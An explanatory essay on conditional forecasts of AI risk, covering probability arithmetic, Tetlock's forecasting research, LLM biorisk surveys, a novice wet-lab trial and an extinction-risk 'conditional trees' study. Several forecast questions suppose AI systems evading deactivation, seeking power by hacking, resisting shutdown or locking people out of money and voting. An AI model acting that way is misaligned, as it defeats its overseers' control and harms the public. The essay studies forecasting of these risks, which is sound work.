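# Conditional forecasts of AI risk and what decision makers need from them

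## What a conditional forecast tells a decision maker, and what it leaves out

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Economists make them when they estimate how a tax cut would affect growth, and intelligence analysts when they estimate how soon a country could build a bomb if it had the material. Much of the public argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also takes this form. One such forecast is that an epidemic is likely if an AI system becomes able to design a virus. Another is that humans are likely to lose control over AI systems if one becomes able to do the work of an AI researcher.

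A conditional forecast of the harm from an AI capability X can be correct and still leave a reader with no idea how likely the harm is, because it doesn't estimate how likely X is. Whether this gap matters depends on what the reader has to decide. A company choosing whether to build a system with capability X, a regulator who can watch for X and respond, and a legislature voting on this year's budget may all start from the same forecast but need different additional information.

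### The probabilities and the rule that joins them

The condition, X, is the event in the "if" part of the claim. The conditional probability, P(H|X), is the probability of harm, H, among the possible futures in which X happens. The unconditional probability, P(H), is the probability of H across all possible futures. The causal probability, P(H|do X), is the probability of H if someone brings X about. It can differ from P(H|X) because learning that X has happened is also evidence about the rest of the world.

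The law of total probability connects the conditional and unconditional figures:

P(H) = P(H|X)P(X) + P(H|not X)P(not X)

The overall risk is an average of the risk with X and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose X is the event that AI systems reach a certain capability in the next ten years, and that harm H is 10% likely if X happens and 1% likely if it does not. If P(X) is 5%, then P(H) is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, which is 1.45%. If P(X) is 80%, the same calculation gives 8.2%. The overall risk is more than five times as high in the second case, even though the conditional forecasts are the same.

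Calculating P(H) with the law of total probability requires three inputs, and a claim of the form "if X, then probably H" supplies only P(H|X). The other two are P(X) and P(H|not X). The latter is easier to forget and can matter just as much. Someone who knows that harm is 10% likely given X, and that X is 5% likely, but who knows nothing about the risk without X, can conclude only that P(H) is between 0.5% and 95.5%.

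The same arithmetic applies to real forecasts of AI risk. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute about a project with 22 participants. The worried participants put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. One question was whether an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would conclude that the most advanced models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Karger said that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that they gave the finding only about a 1% chance. Futures with that finding therefore contribute 0.01 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the sceptics' total. These are rounded group figures, so the result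 is approximate. Someone who heard only the 1% conditional forecast could easily have thought the sceptics were more worried than they were.

### Three decisions that need different numbers

The invented example now includes a safeguard. The harm would cause a loss of 100 units. The safeguard costs 2 units and halves the loss, so it saves 50 units if the harm occurs and nothing otherwise. The calculations below compare expected losses, which assumes that the decision maker is neither especially afraid of a large loss nor indifferent to one.

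A company deciding whether to bring about X needs to know the causal effect of X. If the 10% and the 1% are causal probabilities as well as conditional ones, bringing about X adds 9 percentage points of risk, or an expected loss of 9, so the project is worth it only if its benefits exceed 9. The company doesn't need to estimate P(X) for this comparison, because its own decision determines whether X happens.

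This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that the figures are causal, though. Suppose that X happens in every future where companies race each other and in no others, and that all of the extra harm comes from carelessness caused by the race, not from X. Harm would still be 10% likely in futures with X and 1% likely in futures without it, but a ban on X justified by that gap would achieve nothing. If a race were 5% likely, the overall risk would be 1.45% whether X were forced or prevented. Mistaking correlation for causation in this way can also mislead people who base decisions on conditional markets, which are prediction markets that refund bets unless a stated condition is met.

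Decision makers also often have only partial control over whether X happens. Suppose the risk is 10% if X happens and 1% if it doesn't. A company is certain to reach X if it goes ahead, and its rivals have an 80% chance of reaching X if it holds back. Holding back then lowers the risk from 10% to 8.2%, a reduction of 1.8 percentage points rather than 9. The company therefore needs a forecast of what its rivals will do as well as the conditional forecasts. The argument that "someone else will build it anyway" depends largely on the probability that someone else will, and people who use the argument should state that probability.

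A regulator who can observe X and still install the safeguard before the harm arrives needs the conditional probabilities but not P(X). The safeguard costs 2 and saves an expected 5 if X happens, but only 0.5 if it doesn't. The regulator should therefore buy it only if X happens, whether P(X) is 5% or 80%. AI companies' capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to what a model can do, rely on this reasoning.

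Waiting for X before buying the safeguard works only if the delay adds little to the cost and the regulator can tell when X has happened. If a safeguard bought in a hurry costs 4 instead of 2, waiting gains only 1 in the futures with X, and buying early becomes the better plan once P(X) passes about 43%. Watching for X may also cost money. Suppose a monitoring programme costs 0.3 and the late safeguard still costs 2. The programme is then the best plan when P(X) is between 10% and 80%. Below that range X is too unlikely to be worth watching for, and above it the regulator does better to buy the safeguard straight away. So the regulator may need P(X) to decide whether to wait, even though it doesn't need P(X) to decide how to respond once X has happened.

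**Acting before X is known.** Some safeguards take years to build, and some harms would arrive too soon after X for anyone to respond. A legislature in this position must choose now. Buying the safeguard pays if 50 × P(H) is greater than 2, that is, if P(H) is above 4%. Put the law of total probability in place of P(H) and the requirement becomes

0.01 + 0.09 × P(X) > 0.04

which holds only when P(X) exceeds one third. The table compares buying now with waiting, on the assumption that waiting is free and the safeguard still costs 2 later. Each figure is the expected gain over doing nothing.

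| P(X) | P(H) | Buy now | Wait, and buy only if X happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45% | −1.275 | +0.15 |
| One third | 4% | 0 | +1 |
| 80% | 8.2% | +2.1 | +2.4 |

Free waiting is the best option in every row because it avoids buying a safeguard in the futures where X never happens. A legislature that cannot wait has only the "buy now" column, where P(X) determines whether the value is positive or negative.

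Not everyone who acts early needs a precise forecast of X. In the example, a safeguard that cost less than 0.5 would be worth buying even if X were impossible, and one that cost more than 5 would not be worth buying even if X were certain. P(X) matters only for prices in between, and even then the legislature only has to know whether P(X) is high enough to justify the price. At a price of 2, two advisers who put P(X) at 50% and 90% should both support buying the safeguard.

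A decision about the safeguard still depends on P(X) when nobody states it. A legislator who accepts the other figures and votes for the safeguard acts as though P(X) were above one third, and one who votes against it acts as though P(X) were below that. Karger made a similar point in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, saying that debates about AI policy take for granted that the risks are large enough to matter, but participants rarely state the probability they are starting from. A stated number might well be wrong, but it would at least let people find out whether they disagree about how dangerous X would be or how likely it is.

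### When the condition never comes true

Since so much depends on these numbers, a decision maker will want to know which forecasters to trust, and the usual way to find out is to keep score. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting the probability they really believe. One common version pays 1 minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster believes q and reports r, the expected payment is

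1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on the reported probability r, and it is smallest when r equals q. A forecaster who believes 10% expects a score of 0.91 for honestly reporting 10% and 0.87 for reporting 30%.

The rule extends to conditional forecasts if the forecaster is paid by the formula when X happens and the payment is cancelled when it does not. Forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe, at least when the forecast has no influence on whether X happens. But if X does not happen, the 10% figure goes untested, because any harm that occurs is evidence about P(H|not X). With P(X) at 5%, 19 in every 20 such forecasts can be expected to go untested.

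A 2011 exchange about the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt partly with how serious this is. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts over almost 20 years. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome the same chance. Those who worked from one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than the "foxes", who drew on many. The economist John Cochrane replied that the test had missed what hedgehogs do well, forecasting what happens if a given policy is adopted.

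Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the idea deserved a test but that the test would be very hard to run. Before judging a conditional forecast, someone has to establish that the policy went into effect exactly as the forecaster meant it. Governments usually enact something close to the policy and get a result unlike the predicted one, and the forecaster can then say that the condition was never met. Tetlock reports in the book's fourth chapter that when forecasts by experts in his study failed, the experts insisted that the underlying conditions had not been met. He had mostly asked for forecasts with no "if" in them, and the experts added the conditions afterwards. Collins mentions another favourite excuse, that the forecast had been a near miss, and adds that almost none of the experts made the same allowance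 for rivals whose predictions had failed.

In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson argued that one can test conditional forecasts by scoring only those whose conditions came true. To end up with 100 scored forecasts, a tournament would need about 125 questions if each condition were 80% likely, and about 2,000 if each were 5% likely. The method is sound for recurring questions, such as the effect of a tax change, but it is much less help with a capability that AI will reach once or never. In that case, the best available evidence is a forecaster's record on other conditional questions, and how far that record carries over to AI is a matter of judgement.

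Careful wording can reduce the excuses. Gardner and Tetlock ask for claims that pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could say whether the claim came true without asking what it meant. "If AI becomes smarter than people" fails this test. The question about a METR finding comes much closer to passing because it names a judge and a list of abilities, though people could still argue over how well a model must do at each.

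People tend to overrate detailed chains of events, which gave Gardner and Tetlock another reason to distrust well-worded conditional forecasts. Forecasters often judge mass drowning from a dam collapse in California more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause, which is impossible because the broader event includes the narrower one. Collins reports a related result from Tetlock's experiments, in which experts considering whether Canada would break up gave probabilities that added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock split the same question into many detailed paths, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and those of the foxes to 2.09. A vivid account of how X would lead to H may inflate a reader's estimate in the same way, particularly if the author leaves the reader to supply P(X). Multiplying the probabilities is a partial defence. However convincing the story,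 the chance that X happens and harm follows is 0.5% in the invented example with P(X) at 5%.

A well-known conditional forecast from outside AI dates from October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq. US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would need only "several months to a year" to build a nuclear bomb if it got enough fissile material from another country. Without foreign material, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), Iraq probably could not build one until 2007 to 2009. The agencies had high confidence in the conditional judgement, but the key judgments did not give the likelihood of Iraq getting the material. Neither did the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which gave the time as "within a year". The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the agencies' joint papers on Iraq's nuclear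 programme had consistently put the time at within a year since 1997. The Federation of American Scientists' *Post-Inspection Iraq* lists no indication that Iraq had acquired any such material abroad. David Kay, who led the search for weapons after the invasion, still thought the time estimate "actually fairly conservative", as The Washington Times (2004) reported. He may have been right, but Iraq never obtained the material, so the estimate was never tested. It was useful to officials deciding how closely to guard nuclear stockpiles in the former Soviet Union, and it showed that anyone who hoped to wait might have only months to act after a purchase they could easily miss. But to decide whether the danger of an Iraqi bomb built with foreign material justified a war in 2003, officials also needed the probability that Iraq would get the material, which the estimate did not include.

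## The 2025 survey on AI and man-made epidemics

The condition in a 2025 forecast about AI and epidemics came true, unlike the one in the Iraq estimate, and it did so years earlier than most of the forecasters expected. But when another panel estimated a very similar risk later that year, its median was no higher than the original baseline.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues, including Karger and Tetlock, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how much large language models (LLMs) might add to the risk of an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports the survey. LLMs are the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

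### What the forecasters expected

Participants estimated the chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. Participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached one of thirteen capabilities. One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments with viruses. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 showed that AI could do this. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some other capabilities led to similar estimates and that the superforecasters' answers resembled the experts'.

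The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

These are probably the survey's most useful figures for anyone choosing a policy. The risk is 0.85 percentage points lower with the safeguards, which removes about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. Since each epidemic counted in the survey kills more than 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths in 2028 if they cause the whole difference. They may not, because a world with a screening law may also have other precautions, and some of the experts may have allowed for that.

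A company that discovers that its new model can teach half of non-experts to make influenza can compare the 850 deaths with the cost of the safeguards. A legislature that has to pass a screening law in advance also needs to know how likely AI is to gain that ability. If legislators think there is a 10% chance that AI will have it by 2028, that possibility adds 85 to the number of deaths the law is expected to prevent, on top of any it would prevent if AI lacked the ability. If they think the chance is 50%, it adds 425.

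Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Because the survey had linked that result to a large rise in risk, Williams and colleagues worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to compare existing models with virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025. The conditional forecast was useful at least in giving the researchers a reason to make this comparison.

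### Whether 0.3% and 1.5% fit together

One person can believe both figures only if they think the test result is unlikely. Futures in which AI matches the virologists contribute 1.5% × P(X) to the total risk, and this contribution cannot be larger than the total:

1.5% × P(X) ≤ 0.3%, so P(X) ≤ 20%

P(X) can be as high as 20% only if there is no risk without X. If someone puts the risk without X at 0.2%, then 0.3 = 1.5 × P(X) + 0.2 × (1 − P(X)), so their P(X) must be about 8%.

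The condition was that AI matched the virologists in early 2026. Most participants expected this after 2030, so a probability below 20% is roughly what we would expect them to give it. An expert who gave both median answers could have been consistent, but on learning that AI had matched the virologists, and nothing else important, they should have raised their estimate of the total risk from 0.3% to 1.5%.

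The survey's figures are group medians, though, and medians can violate the law of total probability even when each member's forecasts satisfy it. A hypothetical panel of three shows why.

| Forecaster | P(X) | P(H given X) | P(H given not X) | P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| B | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| C | 5% | 2.0% | 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

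Each of the three forecasters is consistent, but the medians are not, because a 50% chance of a 1.5% risk already makes the total at least 0.75%, and the median total is only 0.3%. That total comes from A, who thinks X matters little, while the median conditional forecast comes from B, who thinks the risk is high with or without X. The medians in a real survey can therefore fail the 20% check even if no forecaster made a mistake. To find out whether the forecasters are consistent, researchers have to apply the rule to each person's answers separately.

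### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help untrained people carry out experiments, which is different from answering questions about them. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research non-profit. They ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates. They gave 76 participants access to the internet without LLMs. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

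The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using LLMs, but nobody taught them biology or told them which protocols to follow. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

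Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts were well above these results, at 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16% and 8%.

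The trial had only nine successes in total, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by the median forecasts. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes in both groups, and calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is much stronger evidence against the forecast that over a quarter of novices would succeed with AI. At a success rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have finished.

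AI appeared to help with parts of the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports success rates of 69% with AI and 55% without for growing cells, and 18% and 12% for producing the virus. The group without AI did slightly better only in DNA assembly, at 18% against 16%. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one of them. Their statistical model, fitted after they had seen the results, combines all the tasks and estimates that AI typically multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but a fivefold benefit from the models of mid-2025 looks very unlikely.

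### Why the risk estimate did not settle near 1.5%

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. When they were asked, o3 had already matched the virologists, so a forecaster who knew this and shared the first panel's median beliefs should have answered about 1.5%. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

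The comparison is imperfect because the two panels had different members. The middle half of the second panel's first-round estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, so a change of membership could move the median a long way. Some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result. Still, at least three quarters of them put the risk at or below 1%. The change of panel probably explains some of the gap. The new wording makes the gap slightly harder to explain, because it allowed an outbreak to count for economic damage alone, which should have raised the estimates if it had any effect.

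The test may also be a weak proxy for the ability that matters. Luca Righetti, who worked on both the survey and the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices with access to o3 and similar models did no better overall in the laboratory than novices without them. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions for such tests in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to pick up by watching. On tasks that need only a computer, however, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with LLMs outperformed novices without them and even some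 experts.

The trial cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the second panel's median was already 0.3% before anyone on it knew the outcome. At that point, the median forecaster still expected AI to more than double the success rate. The disappointing laboratory results may explain the later fall to 0.2%, but the forecasters must have had other reasons for starting so far below 1.5%.

The date in the original condition suggests one. Most of the first panel expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but they had to assume it had happened by early 2026. Someone who accepts that assumption must also accept that AI is years ahead of what they expected, and might reasonably expect faster progress in everything else that could contribute to an epidemic by 2028. The 1.5% would then include a good deal of risk that has little to do with the test. The survey's other figures fit this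 reading. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on the test, and at 1.25% if half of non-experts could actually make influenza. If the score mattered only as a sign that novices could make viruses, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. However, the difference is small enough to be noise.

A conditional forecast that includes this sort of indirect evidence can be right and still be a poor guide once the condition comes true. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if AI passes the test, there is a 25% chance that it is advancing quickly in every field, which would put the risk of an epidemic at 4.5%, and a 75% chance that it is mostly good at tests, which would put the risk at 0.5%. The conditional forecast is 0.25 × 4.5% + 0.75 × 0.5% = 1.5%. If AI then passes and turns out to be mostly good at tests, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 0.5%, but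 the original 1.5% was not a mistake. P(H|X) is an average over every future in which X happens, and by the time X has happened, people know much more about which of those futures they are in.

This may excuse the first panel if the second panel had learned something reassuring enough in the meantime, but it is hard to identify any such news. The result came almost a year before the date in the question, which should have made it more alarming, and Righetti mentions that companies released four new leading models during the trial.

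The first panel may have overreacted to the hypothetical. People who are asked how thirteen capabilities would change a risk may assume that they should change it, and a specific story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, as it did when Tetlock's experts considered the break-up of Canada. There is weak evidence of the same effect in the second survey. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median risk in that case was 0.7%, rising to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. Yet these forecasters had initially expected 27% to succeed with AI, and their median risk then was only 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because they had also expected more people to succeed without AI, but they seem to have worried more about novices succeeding with AI when it was presented as a hypothetical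 than when it was their own prediction.

All of these explanations could be partly true. To separate them, someone would have to ask the original panel the same question again, and also ask how much they had expected AI to improve in other respects.

The episode complicates the idea that a decision maker who can see whether X has happened does not need P(X). A company that had promised to add safeguards once AI matched a team of virologists would have had to add them in April 2025. That might have been the right decision, but the later forecasts did not show the fivefold rise in risk that had seemed to justify the promise. Anthropic has had similar trouble deciding what its own biology thresholds mean once a model approaches them.

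Choosing a condition closer to the harm would help. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses the result of a randomised trial as the condition instead of a test score. The condition is met if AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise influenza by 10 percentage points and an expert panel judges that it could help produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti's model multiplies the number of people who can make a virus by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. Righetti estimates that crossing both thresholds would raise the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group from 0.15% to about 1%. The median estimates of eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%.

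Righetti's condition is much more clearly linked to harm than a test score is, because the ability to make a virus appears directly in the calculation, but it takes far longer to check. The 2025 trial gave no sign that AI had crossed the laboratory threshold. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, on a virus that is generally easier to produce than influenza. But the trial had too few successes to measure a small gain, and it applied only to the models available that summer.

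### How long the trial result will last

Newer models may well do better. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on choosing the right pieces and method, a step in the DNA assembly task that requires no manual skill. Only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people who had requested the correct materials, which made it look as though most had failed at the bench, but many of the 56 had requested several sets and then used the wrong ones.

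Some of the others would no doubt have failed at the lab work even with the right materials. But along with the lack of hands-on experience, bad advice from the models seems to have been an important obstacle, and better models can remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The researchers expect that future trials could find a larger benefit.

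After seeing the 2025 results, the second panel expected only slow change. Its median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 25% success rate that would raise the estimated risk to 0.7% is well above both forecasts, so the possibility of reaching it adds little to the risk the panel expected overall. This conclusion depends on the panel's forecasts of the success rate, which may be unreliable. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would score well on the virology test and overestimated how useful it would be in the laboratory, so it is hard to say in which direction they are likely to be wrong next.

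Repeating the trial would settle more than another round of forecasts. Active Site has committed to repeating it, and Righetti recommends running trials about every six months to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, in the same range as developing a leading biology benchmark. Righetti considers waiting for the next trial tolerable when a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is low. If a company has already released a model in a form it cannot withdraw, a trial that finds a large benefit comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

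Forecasts of this kind no longer require a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models regularly estimate the risk of human-caused epidemics and other disasters. Each model first predicts the best score that any AI will have on a general index of capabilities in six months. It then estimates the risks twice, once assuming the actual score is above its median prediction and once assuming it is below. By definition, a forecaster gives each case a 50% chance, so the condition needs no separate forecast, and the total risk should be the average of the two conditional estimates. The condition also moves as AI improves, so it is less likely to go out of date as the virology test did. However, a general index doesn't identify the ability that would cause an epidemic, so it gives a regulator little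 help in choosing a safeguard.

It is also unclear how well AI models make such forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but the first open problem it lists is whether they can make conditional forecasts.

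## Conditional trees: asking which events would change an expert's mind

The virology test was a poor warning sign. One way to find better signs is to ask people which events would make them more or less worried. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) did this for the risk of human extinction from AI, in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

### From an interview to a question

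The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction, defined as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would change that probability a great deal. They chose the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. The interviewer repeated these steps for later dates, usually around 2050 and 2070. A conditional tree is a diagram of the resulting path, with probabilities at each branch.

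Most of the ideas were too vague to forecast, so the researchers developed them into 75 questions. One expert had imagined AI taking away large numbers of people's control over their own lives, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question lists five ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year, or keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. The question is much easier to judge than the original idea, but it leaves out the inadequate response.

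Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts answered randomly selected questions from the shortlist. For each event X, participants gave P(X) and P(H|X), and the law of total probability then determined P(H|not X).

### The value-of-information formula

McCaslin and colleagues score each question by how much its answer should change a person's forecast:

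VOI = P(X) × D(P(H|X), P(H)) + P(not X) × D(P(H|not X), P(H))

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the new forecast q equals the old forecast p, and it grows as they move apart. Under a proper scoring rule that scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, D is the improvement that someone who now believes q expects from reporting q instead of p. The most informative question possible is whether H itself will happen, which would score −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so the researchers report each question's score as a percentage of that maximum.

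One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1%, the lockout at 0.5%, and extinction given the lockout at 10%. P(H|not X) is then about 0.05%. D is 0.367 if the lockout happens and 0.00015 if it does not, so

VOI = 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198

The maximum for this person is 0.00791, so the question scores 25%. The table compares it with two invented events for the same forecaster.

| P(X) | P(H given X) | P(H given not X) | Score |
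|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 25% |
| 0.001% | 10% | 0.0999% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.7% |

The first two events would both raise the forecast a hundredfold, but the second is so unlikely that the forecaster expects to learn almost nothing by asking about it. The forecaster would expect to learn more from a question with an even chance of changing the forecast by much less. The lockout scores well despite its 0.5% probability only because the forecaster considers extinction even less likely, and futures with a lockout contain half of the total risk.

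The score's formula includes P(X), so the score can help someone decide which events to monitor. A high score doesn't guarantee that the answer will affect any other decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying only if extinction is more than 4% likely, and a forecaster who puts it at 1% would move to 2% or 0%, with equal probability, after learning the answer to some question. That question scores about 12%, higher than almost anything in the study, but the forecaster shouldn't buy the safeguard whichever answer they get.

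### What the two groups found informative

On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8% and the superforecasters at 0.25%. The table gives each group's average probability for six of the events, and the average score.

| Event | Superforecasters: P(X) | Score | Experts: P(X) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
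| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, housing or the internet, by 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that has sought power, for example by hacking, by 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
| Specialists judge that a pathogen able to threaten extinction is feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 39% | 1.4% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is very high, making it safe looks hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 38% | 0.5% | 19% | 10.2% |
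| No aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters learned most from visible harm, while the experts learned more from whether AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. The absence of aligned AGI raised the experts' estimates of extinction risk by half on average and lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this absence as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

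The researchers also asked the superforecasters about ten popular questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but chance could more easily explain it (p = .10). The websites' questions are a weak comparison because users choose them for interest. The superforecasters learned nothing about extinction from whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster, for instance. The shortlist also favoured questions that the same superforecasters had scored highly in the one-minute round. But the average interview question for 2030 still scored only 1.2%, so nearly all of the uncertainty would remain after any one answer. The experts saw only two of the websites' questions. They found one of them, on whether AI will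 match graduate students in an exam by 2040, more informative than all but two of the study's own.

Much of the ranking depends on single answers. The person in the worked example contributed most of the superforecasters' 3.6% score for the lockout question, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. In the one-minute round two months earlier, the same person's answers had given that question a score of 1.8%. The question of whether deep learning revenue will double every two years ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey, although every answer in the one-minute round had implied a score of zero. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.03. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which of these events a regulator should watch.

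The expert scores are no more reliable, with only four to six answers per question. To choose questions for the experts' shortlist, the researchers relied on five colleagues' guesses about what the experts would value. The guesses were poor for 2030, and the experts ranked second a question about AI making purchases that had been drawn at random from the low-scoring questions. The researchers may well have discarded better questions. Since all the experts in the survey were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, the study can't show whether the groups differed because of their training or because of their views on AI.

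Forecasters also disagree about how likely the lockout is. Public estimates range from 7.9% on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* to 34% on Manifold's page of the same title, though few people contributed to them.

The experts thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if the lockout happened. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, found this surprising, because a frightening event might push governments and companies to take more care. P(H|X) combines that reaction with the bad news that AI is dangerous enough to cause a lockout. P(H|do X) leaves out the bad news, so it could be below P(H) even if P(H|X) is well above it. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask participants to separate the two. A regulator can treat a lockout as a warning, but the factor of 1.9 doesn't show how much safer preventing one would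 make the world.

### Answers that do not fit together

The score makes sense only if a person's three probabilities are consistent, and McCaslin and colleagues report that at first they often were not. Forecasters gave answers implying that X and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall, the same mistake people make about the Californian dam. The survey software checked for this mistake and asked them to revise their answers.

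Consistency alone can't show which answer to change. Suppose someone puts P(H) at 1%, P(X) at 20% and P(H|X) at 10%. The last two numbers imply a 2% chance that both X and H happen, which is twice the stated P(H). The person could fix this by raising P(H) to at least 2%, cutting P(X) to 10% or less, or cutting P(H|X) to 5% or less. Whether P(H|X) was the wrong number matters a great deal to a regulator planning what to do once X has happened.

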